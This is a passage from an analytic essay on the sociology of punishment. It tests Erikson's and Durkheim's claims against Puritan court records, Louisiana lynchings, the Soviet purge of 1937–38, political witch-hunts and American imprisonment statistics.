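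The count of church cases is probably too low. Surprisingly few church records survive from the mid- to late seventeenth century, which is most of the period in question, according to the Colonial Society of Massachusetts' *The Colonial Church Records of the First Church of Reading (Wakefield)*. Churches could also discipline only full members, and *That Their Souls May Be Saved*, an article on the minister Jonathan Edwards, notes that full membership declined in the second generation. But even if nine in ten cases have been lost, the county's churches together tried about five offences a year, while the court was entering about 65 convictions.

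The most likely explanation is that the court's zealous magistrates already punished much of the misconduct that churches would otherwise have handled, even absence from services, so congregations had little need to hold trials of their own.

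## Lynching in Louisiana and purges in one-party states

The churches of Essex County could leave punishment to the court, but white crowds in Louisiana in the 1890s bypassed the courts and publicly killed people accused of crimes. The killers seldom hid their identities, and the police let them do it. James Inverarity (1976), in *Populism and Lynching in Louisiana, 1889-1896*, used these killings to test Erikson's claim that communities punish most when they are unsure of their own limits.

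Inverarity saw gaps in *Wayward Puritans* that Louisiana could fill. Most of the evidence about the Puritan trials comes from the colony's leaders, so nobody knows how far ordinary colonists shared their alarm, whereas a lynching typically involved much of the local white population. Erikson had also chosen his boundary crises without an explicit rule. He told Inverarity that he had relied on the nearly unanimous opinion of historians. Louisiana's election returns measure political division without reference to lynching, and its 59 parishes (the state's name for counties) let Inverarity compare many communities in the same crisis.

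Other sociologists applied Erikson's ideas to the Soviet purge of 1936–38 and to political persecution in dozens of countries. These cases are far bloodier than anything in Massachusetts and make it much harder to discuss what "the community" needed without asking who was in charge of it.

### A revolt against white unity

After the Civil War, the federal government gave black men in the South the vote and stationed troops there. White southerners responded by uniting behind the Democratic Party, and from the late 1870s this "Solid South" left them little room to vote differently from each other. Inverarity treats the Solid South as a case of what Durkheim called mechanical solidarity, the unity of people who are alike. Durkheim expected such communities to rely on harsh, ritual punishment, because an offence against their shared beliefs offends everybody.

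The unity hid a conflict between rich and poor whites. Planters and merchants wanted cheap labour, and they wanted northern and British capital for railways. Small farmers wanted lower freight rates and easier credit. In the 1890s many farmers joined the People's Party, or Populists. The Populists told poor whites that their real interest lay in their economic position rather than their race, and asked black farmers for their votes. A Democratic newspaper, the *Tensas Gazette*, complained, "We can no longer depend upon the solidarity of the white race."

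By 1896 the Populists and other opponents of the Democrats held 40 per cent of the seats in the state legislature. They never won the governorship, because in too many places the Democrats controlled both the black vote and the running of elections. The movement then collapsed. The Democrats adopted its demand for inflationary money and removed black citizens from the electoral roll.

The revolt is a reasonable candidate for a boundary crisis, since white Louisianans were most likely to doubt what held them together in these years. The state had about 13 lynching incidents a year from 1892 to 1896, with an average of 17 in the election years of 1892, 1894 and 1896, compared with five a year from 1897 to 1918. Inverarity used a list that the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People had compiled from newspapers. He counted incidents rather than victims, so the New Orleans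 mob's killing of eleven Italian prisoners in 1891 counts as one.

Inverarity does not compare these figures with the years before the revolt, and that comparison supports his argument less strongly. His totals imply about ten incidents a year in 1889–91, before the Populists had run in an election, and about seven a year in 1893 and 1895, when the party was strong but no major election took place. The rise in lynching is therefore linked more clearly to the elections than to the crisis.

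That raises the possibility that whites lynched people at election time to frighten black voters. Inverarity rejected this. If lynching were political intimidation, he reasoned, more of the victims in election years should have faced no criminal accusation. Only 4 of the 43 victims in those years faced none, and 79 per cent were accused of murder or rape, compared with 46 per cent in other years. (The 43 victims are fewer than the 51 or so incidents that his yearly average implies, so the two counts presumably cover different cases.) He also found no sign that mobs had singled out politically active black men and accused them of crimes, and he added that political murder was so common that nobody needed to disguise it.

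This argument rules out very little, because a mob that hangs a man for an alleged rape a month before an election frightens his neighbours whether or not he ever took part in politics. The accusation may even make the killing more useful, since it draws a larger crowd and embarrasses no one afterwards.

### Measuring solidarity

Nobody can observe mechanical solidarity directly, so Inverarity inferred it. In his model, certain features of a parish produce solidarity among its whites, and solidarity in turn produces votes for the Democrats and lynchings:

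$$F = a_1X_1 + a_2X_2 + a_3X_3 + E, \qquad Y_k = b_kF + e_k$$

*F* is the unmeasured solidarity. The causes, *X*, are the black share of the parish's population, whether the parish had any urban population, and how religiously uniform it was. The consequences, *Y*, are the Democratic share of the vote for president in 1892 and for governor in 1896, and the number of lynchings from 1889 to 1896. *E* and *e* stand for everything the model leaves out. The *a*s and *b*s are the strengths of the connections, which Inverarity estimated from the correlations among the six measured variables.

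He expected whites to unite where black voters could decide an election between them, and to be less united in towns, where people's origins and occupations were more varied. Louisiana was Catholic in the south and Protestant in the north. He measured a parish's religious uniformity as 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its Catholic share, so the index is lowest where Catholics and Protestants were evenly mixed.

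In the fitted model, the black share of the population almost entirely determines solidarity. Religious uniformity and towns each add a little. Inverarity expected towns to reduce solidarity, though only 14 parishes had any urban population, and most of those had nothing bigger than a small town. Solidarity has a moderate effect on lynching. The model's predicted correlations are close enough to the real ones to narrowly pass a standard test. If the model were exactly right, chance would produce a mismatch at least this large about 7 times in 100.

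Inverarity then tested the rival explanation he called the most pedestrian and most plausible, that parishes with more black residents had more lynchings because they had more potential victims. When he allowed the number of black residents to affect lynching directly, the effect of solidarity fell by more than half. He concluded that solidarity still had an effect. He therefore qualified Erikson's theory, arguing that boundary crises cause waves of punishment only to the extent that a community has mechanical solidarity.

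The correlations behind the model are modest:

| Feature of the parish | Correlation with lynchings |
|---|---|
| Number of black residents | 0.42 |
| Black share of the population | 0.30 |
| Democratic vote for president, 1892 | 0.25 |
| Democratic vote for governor, 1896 | 0.21 |
| Any urban population | 0.17 |
| Religious uniformity | −0.01 |

With 59 parishes, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and neither Democratic vote correlates that strongly with lynching. The link between votes and lynching also depends heavily on race. Inverarity's figures imply that among parishes with the same black share of the population, the correlation between lynchings and the vote for governor is only 0.03, and for the 1892 vote it is 0.17. What he calls solidarity is therefore almost the same thing as the black share of the population. He acknowledges that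 this share may stand for several different processes, and that someone with another theory could read *F* as the frustration of individual whites.

### What survives of the Louisiana result

In 1977 the *American Sociological Review*, which had published Inverarity's article, printed criticisms of it by Whitney Pope and Charles Ragin, by Ira Wasserman and by Richard Bagozzi, along with his reply. The biggest difficulties are plain from the article's own reasoning and numbers.

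Inverarity introduces election returns as a measure of how severe the crisis was, and by that measure the crisis was mildest where nearly everybody still voted Democratic. But his model also treats a high Democratic vote as a sign of strong solidarity, and he counts it in Erikson's favour that lynchings were more common where the vote was high. If they had been more common in the Populist parishes, he could have said that communities punish most where the crisis is worst, which is what Erikson originally predicted. The parish comparison supports the idea that united communities punish more, but it hardly bears on whether doubt about the community's identity makes them do it.

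The vote for governor is also a poor measure of what white people felt. Black men could still vote in 1896, and when they were free to choose they mostly supported the Republicans. Yet parishes with more black residents recorded a higher Democratic vote for governor, with a correlation of about 0.65. In that year's presidential election, which contemporaries considered fair, the correlation was −0.10. Inverarity reports both figures in a footnote and takes the gap as a rough sign of fraud. The two elections aren't perfectly comparable, because the Populists backed the Democratic candidate for president. Even so, the obvious reading is that a large Democratic majority for governor meant that local planters could coerce black voters or invent their votes. Such parishes may well have had more lynchings, but the planters' power over black people would then explain both the majorities and the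 lynchings.

He finds further support in what happened around the turn of the century, when lynching declined even though racial hostility grew. This suggests to him that lynching followed the crisis in white unity and not the amount of hatred. 64 Parishes, an encyclopedia of Louisiana, gives a simpler explanation. Once segregation was in place and the constitution of 1898 had shut black citizens out of politics, whites had less need for frequent displays of terror. The number of black registered voters in Louisiana fell from 130,334 in 1896 to 1,342 by 1904. Something similar may have happened in North Carolina. *The Gallows, the Mob, and the Vote* recounts how the sociologist Charles Phillips compared lynchings with legal executions there. The two tended to rise and fall together from 1889 to 1903, but then the connection vanished, which Phillips attributed to the disenfranchisement of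 the state's black voters in 1900.

Later researchers disagree about whether Populism increased the number of lynchings. Chamberlain and Yanus (2022), in *The Southern Farmers’ Alliance, Populists, and lynching*, list studies on both sides. They studied the Farmers' Alliance, from which the Populist Party grew, in North and South Carolina from 1888 to 1895. In South Carolina, counties with more local Alliance branches had more lynchings, but Chamberlain and Yanus found no such connection in North Carolina.

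The contrast between the two states is a problem for the boundary claim. North Carolina had the most successful Populist Party in the South, and a coalition of Populists and Republicans took over its legislature in 1894. White unity broke down there more completely than anywhere else, but mobs killed black residents in 13 incidents, compared with 28 in South Carolina. In South Carolina, the Democrats under Ben Tillman, who openly supported lynching, had absorbed the farmers' movement before it could become a rival party. Inverarity's qualification could account for this, since South Carolina's whites stayed more united, but the theory would then predict lynching where the crisis did not happen. South Carolina also had more black residents, and 41 incidents in two states are too few to settle much.

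None of this refutes the finding that lynching rose at elections, or Inverarity's description of lynching as a public ritual of punishment. Ordinary people took part as well as leaders, which Erikson could never show for the Puritan trials.

### Limits from Moscow

Louisiana's lynchings bear on the boundary claim, but the Soviet purge is a better test of the constancy claim, because the number of people the state treated as enemies rose enormously in a few months. In his study of the purge, *The Manufacture of Deviance* (1972), Walter Connor started from generalisations, including the constancy claim, that Erikson and others had drawn from the witch-hunts of America, England and continental Europe. He concluded that under some conditions the amount of deviance can increase radically and quickly.

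The main condition, in his view, is a special, repressive system of control. It also helps if the state has a seemingly inexpensive way to isolate large numbers of people. The criticism is shrewd because it accepts Erikson's reasoning about limited capacity. If capacity sets the number of deviants, a government that can expand its capacity can also increase that number. The Soviet police could expand quickly and dispense with ordinary trials, and the camps put prisoners to work, so each new prisoner looked like a small expense or even a gain.

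Evidence from the Soviet archives, which historians could not use until long after Connor wrote, strengthened his case. Goldman (2015) says in *The Social Origins of Terror and Repression in the Soviet Union* that the authorities convicted over 1.3 million people of "counter-revolutionary crimes" in 1937 and 1938 and executed 683,000 of them. Archival totals that J. Arch Getty, Gábor Rittersporn and Viktor Zemskov published in 1993 show about 1,100 executions in 1936 and 353,000 in 1937, more than 300 times as many.

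According to the same historians, the population of the camps and labour colonies rose during 1937 from about 1.2 million to 1.9 million, even though the police were shooting so many of the people they arrested. Erikson's explanation for the Quakers in Essex, that one kind of offender had displaced the others, would not account for this increase, because the total number of prisoners should then have stayed about the same.

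Some of this killing followed an actual quota. On 30 July 1937 Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the Soviet security police (the NKVD), signed Order 00447 against former kulaks (peasants whom the state had classed as rich), criminals and "other anti-Soviet elements". The order set limits for each region on how many people the police were to shoot and how many they were to send to camps or prisons for eight to ten years. The Moscow region's limits, for example, were 5,000 executions and 30,000 sentences to camp or prison. For the whole country the limits came to a little over a quarter of a million people, about 75,000 of whom were to be shot.

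Earlier that month Stalin had asked regional party leaders how many returned kulaks and criminals they had and how many of these should be shot. Moscow then set the limits, which were not based on investigations of particular suspects. Local police chiefs could arrest fewer people than their limit without asking anyone. They could not exceed it on their own authority, but the order told them to apply if they needed more. Region after region did, and Moscow usually agreed. In January 1938 the leadership added 57,200 people to the limits in a single decision and assigned 48,000 of them to the first category.

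Yezhov had planned to finish in four months, but the operation lasted until November 1938. By then, according to the historians Rolf Binner and Marc Junge, the police had sentenced about 767,000 people under the order and shot about 387,000 of them. These totals were nearly three times the original limit for sentences and about five times the limit for executions.

This is almost the reverse of Erikson's quota, which nobody sets deliberately. In 1937 a few men chose the number of arrests, and other officials had to find people to match it. The number didn't stay steady, because officials could show zeal by asking for a higher one and risked looking soft on enemies if they stopped early, and the arrests continued until Stalin ended them.

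In one respect, the Soviet police did behave as Erikson's overstaffed court would. When given a quota, they stretched the category until enough people fitted it. The labels were loose even before the order. Shearer's *The Tale of the Kulak Cow* describes a 1935 case from Western Siberia in which officials branded a cow an enemy of the people. He reads the case as evidence that categories such as "kulak" had become extremely blurred, under a regime that could not cope with the upheavals its own economic and social policies had caused.

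Blurred categories and social upheaval look like a boundary crisis, and Erikson's theory fits the three Moscow show trials of 1936–38 quite well. The defendants were famous old Communists, newspapers printed their confessions, and the whole country learned what a traitor was supposed to be. But the trials had only a few dozen defendants. Under Order 00447, boards of three officials sentenced people in their absence, and the police shot them in secret and lied to their families about it. Neighbours noticed the arrests and were no doubt frightened, but hardly anyone heard what the victims were supposed to have done, so people could not have learned from the operation where the boundary was.

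Goldman's account of the leadership's motives helps explain the secrecy. She says Stalin and his circle feared that former opponents within the party would join forces with discontented groups, such as peasants who had lost their land. A government can prevent such an alliance by killing its potential members or sending them to camps, and it doesn't need to do this in public.

### Party systems and political witch-hunts

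The American sociologist Albert Bergesen looked for a general pattern behind such persecutions in *Political Witch Hunts* (1977). He compared about forty countries in the 1950s and 1960s, using news digests to count how often a government accused people of subversion or arrested them for it. He also recorded how many areas of life the accusations reached, such as the army, the universities, the economy and the arts.

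Bergesen found that one-party states had the most witch-hunting and that their hunts spread to the most areas of life. His explanation comes from Durkheim. A party in a multi-party system represents a section of the population, whereas a single ruling party claims to represent the whole nation. Where every part of life is supposed to serve the nation's purposes, a badly run factory or an abstract painting can look like an attack on the nation. Persecution then works as a ritual that maintains the sense of common purpose.

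This explains why the search for enemies extends to people with no power, which a simple account of dictators removing their rivals does not. The amount of political deviance also varied with the form of government, which counts against the claim that the level of deviance is constant, at least for deviance of this kind.

But one-party states also differ from others in ways unrelated to ritual. Their governments can persecute people more easily and safely because there is no opposition to expose a false accusation and no independent court to throw it out. Cotterrell (1991), in *The Durkheimian Tradition in the Sociology of Law*, cites research that consistently links political centralisation, which Durkheim had treated as secondary, with more repression and harsher punishment. Comparing party systems cannot separate the two explanations, because one-party rule gives a government unchecked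 power and the claim to speak for the whole nation at the same time. Such a comparison also does not test Erikson's prediction that a country hunts more subversives when its identity is in doubt, which would require studying the same country over time.

### Whose boundary?

Conflict theorists hold that laws and prosecutions serve the interests of whoever has the power to make them. In 1964, for example, the American sociologist William Chambliss argued that England's vagrancy laws began in 1349, after the Black Death had killed much of the workforce, as a way for landowners to make the surviving labourers work for low wages. In his account, the laws fell into disuse when landowners no longer needed them, and Parliament revived them in the sixteenth century to protect merchants' goods from robbers. On this view, the definition of vagrancy changed mainly because a different group needed protecting,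 rather than because of the moral feelings of the English as a whole.

Steven Lukes and Andrew Scull, whose objections Cotterrell summarises, say that Durkheim treated law as an undistorted reflection of a society's morality and ignored the interests of the people who make and apply it. They also say his claim that punishment holds society together is too vague to assess until somebody specifies which institutions count as "society" and what would collapse without the punishment. These objections matter in Louisiana, where the unity that lynching may have restored was among white people and chiefly benefited planters, who would have lost a great deal if poor whites and black farmers had voted together. It was a disaster for the black residents, who were about half the population.

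The two theories can both be partly right about the same event. The sociologist Stewart Tolnay, who studied southern lynching for many years with E. M. Beck, told UGA Research Magazine that he would give most of the responsibility to local politicians who used racism as a political tool. That is a conflict theorist's answer. But politicians can use racism this way only if people already care about the boundary between black and white, and Beck pointed out that the system also needed people who approved of the mobs without ever joining one. Conflict theory is better at explaining who starts a persecution and who gains by it than why a crowd of poor farmers would turn out for a killing that helped their landlords.

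Turkel, in *Testing Durkheim*, argues that evidence can neither confirm nor refute the central hypotheses of Durkheim's legal theories, and is better used to develop them. That seems too pessimistic about the boundary claim, since it and conflict theory predict different things. The best test cases would be crises that unsettle a community's identity without threatening anyone's wealth or position, such as the loss of an old enemy or the collapse of a shared prophecy. Erikson would expect more punishment after them, and a conflict theorist would not. The opposite case is a strike or tax revolt that threatens the rulers without unsettling the community's identity. If such threats lead to waves of persecution and identity crises alone do not, that would count against the boundary claim.

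The way a persecution ends is also evidence of its cause. If the powerful are protecting their interests, they should stop when those interests are safe, or when the accusations begin to reach them, as happened in Salem after the girls named the governor's wife. If a community is looking for its boundary, punishment should continue until people agree where it is, no matter who gets hurt. Louisiana can't show which explanation is right, because the constitution of 1898 secured the Democrats' power and settled the question of white supremacy at the same time.

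Secrecy is probably the most practical test for telling punishments that teach a community its boundaries from those that remove rivals, since historians can usually find out whether a government publicised its punishments. Only the first kind needs an audience, so lynching looks much more like what Erikson described than the secret Order 00447 does, although publicity can also serve to intimidate.

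When a community in the historical record is in doubt about itself, some of its members usually also have something to gain from persecuting others. An experimenter can come closer to isolating the effect of doubt by threatening some groups of strangers and not others, as Pat Lauderdale did in 1976.

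## Imprisonment rates and the changing list of crimes

Governments count their prisoners every year, so prison statistics are a longer and more orderly record of punishment than the court books of Essex County. In the early 1970s, the American figures looked like the best evidence yet for the constancy claim. The United States had held about 110 prisoners per 100,000 people through the Depression, a world war and the rising crime of the 1960s. In *A Theory of the Stability of Punishment*, Blumstein and Cohen (1973) argued that the rate stayed stable because a society stops punishing its mildest offences when crime rises and starts punishing new offences when crime falls.

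The imprisonment rate was already climbing when Blumstein and Cohen's article came out, and by 2007 it was about five times as high, which discredited their theory that the rate stays stable. But they had described more exactly than Durkheim or Erikson how a community might replace old crimes with new ones, and their account is still worth comparing with the offences that governments have dropped and added.

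### How a society might keep punishment steady

Like Durkheim and Erikson, Blumstein and Cohen count only the crimes that a society recognises and punishes, because nobody knows how many others there are. Their theory is therefore that the amount of punishment stays constant even when people's conduct changes.

They place everyone's conduct on a single scale, from compulsively moralistic at one end to severely criminal at the other. Conduct beyond a threshold, *B*₀, counts as crime. The total amount of punishment is

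$$\alpha=\int_{B_0}^{\infty} g(x)\,C(x)\,f(x)\,dx$$

Here *f*(*x*) describes how many people behave in the way point *x* represents, *C*(*x*) is the chance that the authorities arrest and convict such a person, and *g*(*x*) is the severity of the punishment.

If conduct improves, fewer people lie beyond the threshold and α falls, so the society lowers the threshold until α is back at its usual level. If conduct gets worse, the society can raise the threshold, convict less often or shorten its sentences. According to Blumstein and Cohen, it would do so because prisons are expensive and take people out of work, and because a state that brands too many people as criminals risks turning them and their friends against it. The level of α results from many small contests in which judges, prosecutors, juries and legislators each win some and lose some, and no official aims at a particular value.

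They also say that a society with more crime may keep the same threshold and accept more punishment. This is realistic, but it means that a rise in punishment during a crime wave would not clearly be evidence against their claim.

α can also stay constant while the share of deviants changes. If courts convict half as many people and punish them twice as severely, α stays the same, but the share of people the community treats as criminals falls by half. The imprisonment rate has the same drawback because it counts the people in prison on a given day. A rate of 110 could mean that 110 people in every 100,000 enter prison each year and stay for one year, or that 22 enter and stay for five.

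Blumstein and Cohen expected more uniform societies to imprison fewer people. In their model, people press for the punishment of anyone who behaves worse than they do, and they press harder the wider the gap. Wide gaps are rare where people are much alike, so a society of saints should punish very little. Durkheim would answer that saints react strongly to small gaps. The model allows for this, because Blumstein and Cohen let the pressure for a given gap vary between societies. But it does not specify which effect is larger, so nobody can use it to predict how much the saints would punish.

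### Forty-one years at about 110

Blumstein and Cohen's evidence comes from annual counts of prisoners in the United States and Norway. The Norwegian figures came from the criminologist Nils Christie.

| Country and years | Average prisoners per 100,000 | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1930–70 | 110.2 | 8.9 | 8.1% |
| United States, without 1938–45 | 109.6 | 5.9 | 5.4% |
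| Norway, 1880–1964 | 52.5 | 8.2 | 15.6% |

The American population grew by two-thirds over these years, which makes the steadiness more impressive. Norway's lower average also fits the expectation about uniform societies. Other countries fit less well. Finland, whose people were about as alike as Norway's, held nearly 190 prisoners per 100,000 around 1950 and only about 60 by the late 1990s, after its officials had set out to imprison fewer people. Contrary evidence had also appeared much earlier. Zimring (2010), in *The Scale of Imprisonment in the United States*, points out that the journal that published Blumstein and Cohen had carried an article by Edwin Sutherland in 1934 about the decline of imprisonment in England.

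The years that Blumstein and Cohen left out of the second row of the table are probably the most revealing. The American imprisonment rate fell from 131.5 in 1940 to 95.5 in 1945, and they explain that the armed forces took many men who might otherwise have gone to prison. Their explanation is sensible but conflicts with the theory. If the country had needed to imprison about 110 people in every 100,000, the courts should have replaced the missing young men by punishing lesser offences or lengthening sentences. The courts may have had too little time to adjust, but the rate was below 100 from 1944 to 1946.

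The 1960s pose the opposite problem for Blumstein and Cohen's theory. The rate of serious reported crime rose by 144 per cent between 1960 and 1970, yet the imprisonment rate fell from 118.6 to 96.7. The number of prisoners had been falling since 1961, so the prisons had not run out of room. The theory can explain why punishment failed to rise with crime, but it predicts a roughly stable imprisonment rate, and the rate fell by nearly a fifth.

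Arrest figures show the police becoming more lenient in some areas. Arrests fell for seven of 29 types of offence that the FBI counted, although those for disorderly conduct fell only after 1965. Six of the seven had no obvious victim. Blumstein and Cohen had predicted this, since a society can ignore gambling more easily than robbery.

| Offence | Arrests in 1970 | Change since 1960 |
|---|---|---|
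| Violent crimes | 242,000 | +83% |
| Property crimes | 1,029,000 | +87% |
| Drug offences | 346,000 | +741% |
| Drunkenness | 1,513,000 | −14% |
| Vagrancy | 101,000 | −42% |
| Gambling | 85,000 | −38% |
| Suspicion | 70,000 | −56% |
| Sex offences other than rape and prostitution | 49,000 | −23% |
| All offences | 6,500,000 | +31% |

Drug use also has no obvious victim, but arrests for it rose more than eightfold. The criminologist Marvin Wolfgang and his colleagues had followed the records of 9,945 Philadelphia boys. By 1963 the police had made 10,214 arrests among them, only one for narcotics. Blumstein and Cohen thought that drug use had spread too fast for the law to keep up, and that tolerance would follow. They noted that Congress had reduced possession of marijuana for personal use to a misdemeanour in 1970, and that a national commission had recommended in 1972 that it not be an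 offence at all.

They also noticed that arrests for handling stolen property had risen by 359 per cent, far faster than arrests for burglary or larceny. They interpret this to mean that prosecutors were charging many thieves with the lesser offence, which was easier to prove and carried a lighter sentence. If so, the threshold had not moved and only the severity had changed.

The table also helps show whether drug arrests replaced the ones the police had stopped making. If the percentages hold for all the agencies that reported in 1970, the police made about 490,000 fewer arrests that year than in 1960 for the offences in decline, and about 305,000 more for drugs. But total arrests rose by about 1.5 million, more than twice as fast as the population, so the police were not just exchanging one kind of arrest for another. Blumstein and Cohen regard arrest as a kind of punishment, so in the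 1960s one form of punishment was growing while another, imprisonment, shrank. To say whether α had stayed constant, they would have needed to know how many arrests amount to the same punishment as a year in prison.

### The California test

Blumstein and Moitra (1979), in *An Analysis of the Time Series of the Imprisonment Rate*, took the hypothesis to the individual American states. By then other sociologists had begun to ask whether a flat line was the right kind of evidence. A rate can stay flat for decades without anything holding it there. To show that something does, a researcher has to find that the rate tends to fall after it has been unusually high and to rise after it has been unusually low. The simplest equation for this is

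$$r_t-r_{t-1}=-\lambda\,(r_{t-1}-r^{*})+e_t$$

where *r*ₜ is the rate in year *t*, *r*\* is its usual level, *e*ₜ is whatever else happened that year, and λ is the strength of the pull back to normal. The hypothesis requires λ to be clearly above zero.

Berk, Rauma and colleagues (1981), in *Test of the Stability of Punishment Hypothesis*, used models from macroeconomics that represent such a pull explicitly. They applied the models to California from 1851, when its prison system opened, to 1970, and found no evidence for the hypothesis. Berk, Rauma and Messinger (1982), in *Further Test of the Stability of Punishment Hypothesis*, used spending instead of prisoner numbers. They compared the state's annual spending on corrections with its spending on other public services from 1860 to 1970, and the results did not support the hypothesis either.

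These results matter because both series stop in 1970, before the great rise in imprisonment began. The hypothesis failed in California during years when the national figures seemed to confirm it. A defender could reply that it applies only in the absence of major upheavals, and that California went from a gold rush to being the most populous state in the country. But few places have gone 120 years without an upheaval, so the hypothesis would then explain very little.

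Blumstein and Cohen's own national figures are not much more encouraging. Fitting the equation above to their 41 annual rates gives a λ between 0.1 and 0.2, depending on whether one allows for rises and falls tending to come in runs. Neither estimate is reliably different from zero by the usual statistical standard. The rate may have had a weak pull towards 110, but 41 years are too few to show it.

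### The rise after 1972

The National Research Council's *Incarceration and Violent Crime* (1994) puts the lowest American imprisonment rate of the post-war decades at 93 per 100,000, in 1972. According to Zimring, the rate then rose every year for thirty years and reached 502 in 2007. Between 1930 and 1970, the highest annual rate had been only 38 per cent above the lowest. Zimring calls Blumstein and Cohen's article probably the most important on imprisonment in its journal's first century, and certainly the most ironically timed.

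Between 1985 and 1987, 46 of the 50 states reached their highest imprisonment rates in a century. Zimring explains that such widespread growth was surprising because the fifty states and the federal government each run their own prisons, so one would expect increases in some places to offset decreases in others. He also finds no general trend towards laws that created more crimes or lengthened sentences in the first fifteen years of the growth. Prosecutors and judges sent more people to prison by using the wide discretion they already had. State prisons held about 205,000 people in 1972 and 800,000 in 1991 under broadly similar laws.

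In Blumstein and Cohen's terms, the authorities convicted more offenders and punished them more severely, while the threshold hardly moved. The boom is therefore strong evidence against stable punishment but provides little evidence about whether communities invent new crimes. It also weakens Erikson's capacity argument, as the growth of the Soviet camps did, because when the cells filled up, prison officials put two or three people in each and legislators paid for more cells.

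In *Crime and Punishment in the United States Over 20 Years*, Blumstein (1995) accepted that the stable period was over. He reported that the imprisonment rate had stayed near 110 from 1924 to 1974 and then grown exponentially to more than 350 over the next twenty years, while reported crime fluctuated around a stable average. His theory had described the reverse, with punishment staying level while conduct changed. He observed that the additional prisoners were mainly drug offenders, the group for whom he and Cohen had expected tolerance to grow.

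He later gave a political explanation in *Stability of punishment. What happened and what next?* (2003). While the public took little interest in crime, the people who ran the criminal justice system kept the imprisonment rate steady. Once crime became a major public concern, politicians found that they could win votes by being tough on it, and the rate grew by 6 to 8 per cent a year. On this account, the hypothesis still holds in a narrower form, as a claim about what professionals do when the public pays little attention. It would be more convincing if he had made the exception for public concern before 1973, and California's professionals apparently did not keep the rate steady.

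According to the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics, the national rate peaked at a little over 500 in 2007 and 2008. It fell to about 350 by the end of 2021 and was about 360 at the end of 2023, still more than three times the old average of 110 that it had left fifty years earlier. Changes in crime do not explain the turning points well, because crime began falling in the early 1990s and the imprisonment rate kept rising for another fifteen years.

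### Moynihan's relabelled deviance and Krauthammer's reply

In the middle of the prison boom, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a sociologist and senator for New York, argued that Americans were punishing too little. In *Defining Deviancy Down* (1993), he took from Erikson the idea that a community can "afford to recognize" only a certain number of deviants. He thought deviant behaviour in the United States had grown past that number, so Americans had begun to call much of it normal. He named the supposed limit "the Durkheim constant" and wrote that Durkheim seemed never to have considered the possibility of too much crime. Durkheim did consider that possibility, and he did not propose such a limit.

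Moynihan describes three ways in which people relabelled deviance. Some did it to help, such as the reformers who believed that new drugs and local clinics could replace asylums. They moved most patients out of New York's mental hospitals, which had 93,314 adult residents in 1955 and 11,363 in 1992. The federal government had planned 2,000 community centres for such patients but helped build only about 482, and many former patients became homeless.

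Others relabelled deviance because they benefited from it. Over thirty years, the proportion of white children born to unmarried mothers rose from 1 in 40 to 1 in 5, and the proportion of black children from 1 in 5 to 2 in 3. Moynihan thought the professions that served these families gained money and prestige from the situation, and so had little reason to treat it as a problem. Finally, people got used to violence. When gangsters murdered seven men in Chicago on St Valentine's Day 1929, the killings became a national legend. In 1992, a story about three people shot in the head in a Bronx apartment, with a baby hidden under the bed, ran at the bottom of a page in the second section of the *New York Times*.

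The columnist Charles Krauthammer replied later in 1993 with "Defining Deviancy Up", an essay in *The New Republic*. He accepted Moynihan's argument that Americans were treating deviant conduct as normal, but argued that they were also treating normal conduct as deviant. His examples were an expanding definition of child abuse that made ordinary families look dangerous, an expanding definition of rape that took in much ordinary sex, and campus rules against offensive speech. He thought this was partly a deliberate attempt to make middle-class life look no better than the alternatives. He also suggested that people who felt helpless against real criminals were satisfying themselves with easier targets.

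Together, the two essays describe something like the exchange of crimes that Blumstein and Cohen proposed, but they fit Erikson's capacity argument poorly. A community with more deviants than it can handle has good reason to ignore some of them and no reason to look for more. Krauthammer needed a different motive, such as ideology or frustration, to explain the additions, and the quota added nothing to that explanation.

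Moynihan's strongest evidence is the emptying of the mental hospitals. In 1955 New York kept nearly 600 of every 100,000 residents in state mental hospitals, more than five times the national imprisonment rate. Blumstein and Cohen had mentioned mental institutions as another form of control but left them for later, which turned out to be a large omission. In *From the Asylum to the Prison* (2006), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt added mental hospital patients to prisoners and found that the combined rate had exceeded 700 per 100,000 adults through the late 1930s, the 1940s and the 1950s. It fell to a deep low in the 1970s as the hospitals emptied, then rose again as the prisons filled. Both that low and the difference between the two groups count against the idea that a quota was kept up by slowly exchanging patients for prisoners. The hospitals had held many women and old people, while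 the new prisoners were mostly young men.

His evidence about crime is weaker. He cites a finding that Americans reported only 38 per cent of crimes in 1990 as a sign that they had come to accept crime, but a single year's figure cannot show a change. He also admits near the end that the country was building prisons "at a prodigious rate" and that Congress was competing to think up new capital offences, which would be unlikely if people had stopped minding crime. A small newspaper story about a murder may show that people find murder less surprising, not that they find it acceptable.

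He was right that Americans had come to accept births outside marriage, which have made up about 40 per cent of the total since around 2008. But the quota also implies that if Americans had relabelled single motherhood because they had too much deviance to deal with, some of the old stigma should have returned when other deviance declined. The national murder rate fell by more than 40 per cent between 1991 and 2000, but the stigma did not return. The simpler explanation is that people changed their minds about marriage.

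Child protection data offer a similar check on Krauthammer. Reports of abuse and neglect rose from about 670,000 in 1976 to almost three million in 1993. He would expect this rise if people were widening the definition, but better detection would also produce it. Confirmed cases of sexual abuse then fell by about 60 per cent between 1992 and 2010. If agencies needed a steady supply of cases, we would expect them to have widened the definition enough to offset this decline. Confirmed neglect fell much less than abuse, but the overall rate of confirmed victims still dropped from about 15 per 1,000 children in 1993 to about 9 by 2010.

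New York City came closest to acting as both theories predict, punishing smaller faults as large ones became rarer. Between the early 1990s and 2010, murders there fell by more than two-thirds while arrests for misdemeanours nearly doubled. But the police had adopted this policy when crime was very high, on the theory that petty disorder leads to worse crime, which is Tarde's reason for minding small faults. In the 2010s they abandoned much of it, and misdemeanour arrests fell by about half while murders declined further, so the fall in crime had evidently not made strict policing inevitable.

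### Offences dropped and offences added

The constancy claim requires that when a community stops punishing one offence, it starts punishing about as many people for new ones. Adding statutes is not enough. By one well-known count, the United States had about 4,450 federal crimes at the end of 2007, compared with an estimated 3,000 in the early 1980s, but prosecutors have hardly ever used many of them.

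At first sight, British lawmakers have often replaced one crime with another. When Parliament abolished the crime of witchcraft in 1736, the same Act made it an offence to pretend to have magical powers. England abolished the offence of blasphemy in 2008, two years after legislating against stirring up religious hatred. A Scottish Act of 2021 abolished blasphemy and created offences of stirring up hatred. The Suicide Act of 1961 ended the prosecution of people who had tried to kill themselves but kept a penalty of up to fourteen years in prison for anyone who helped them.

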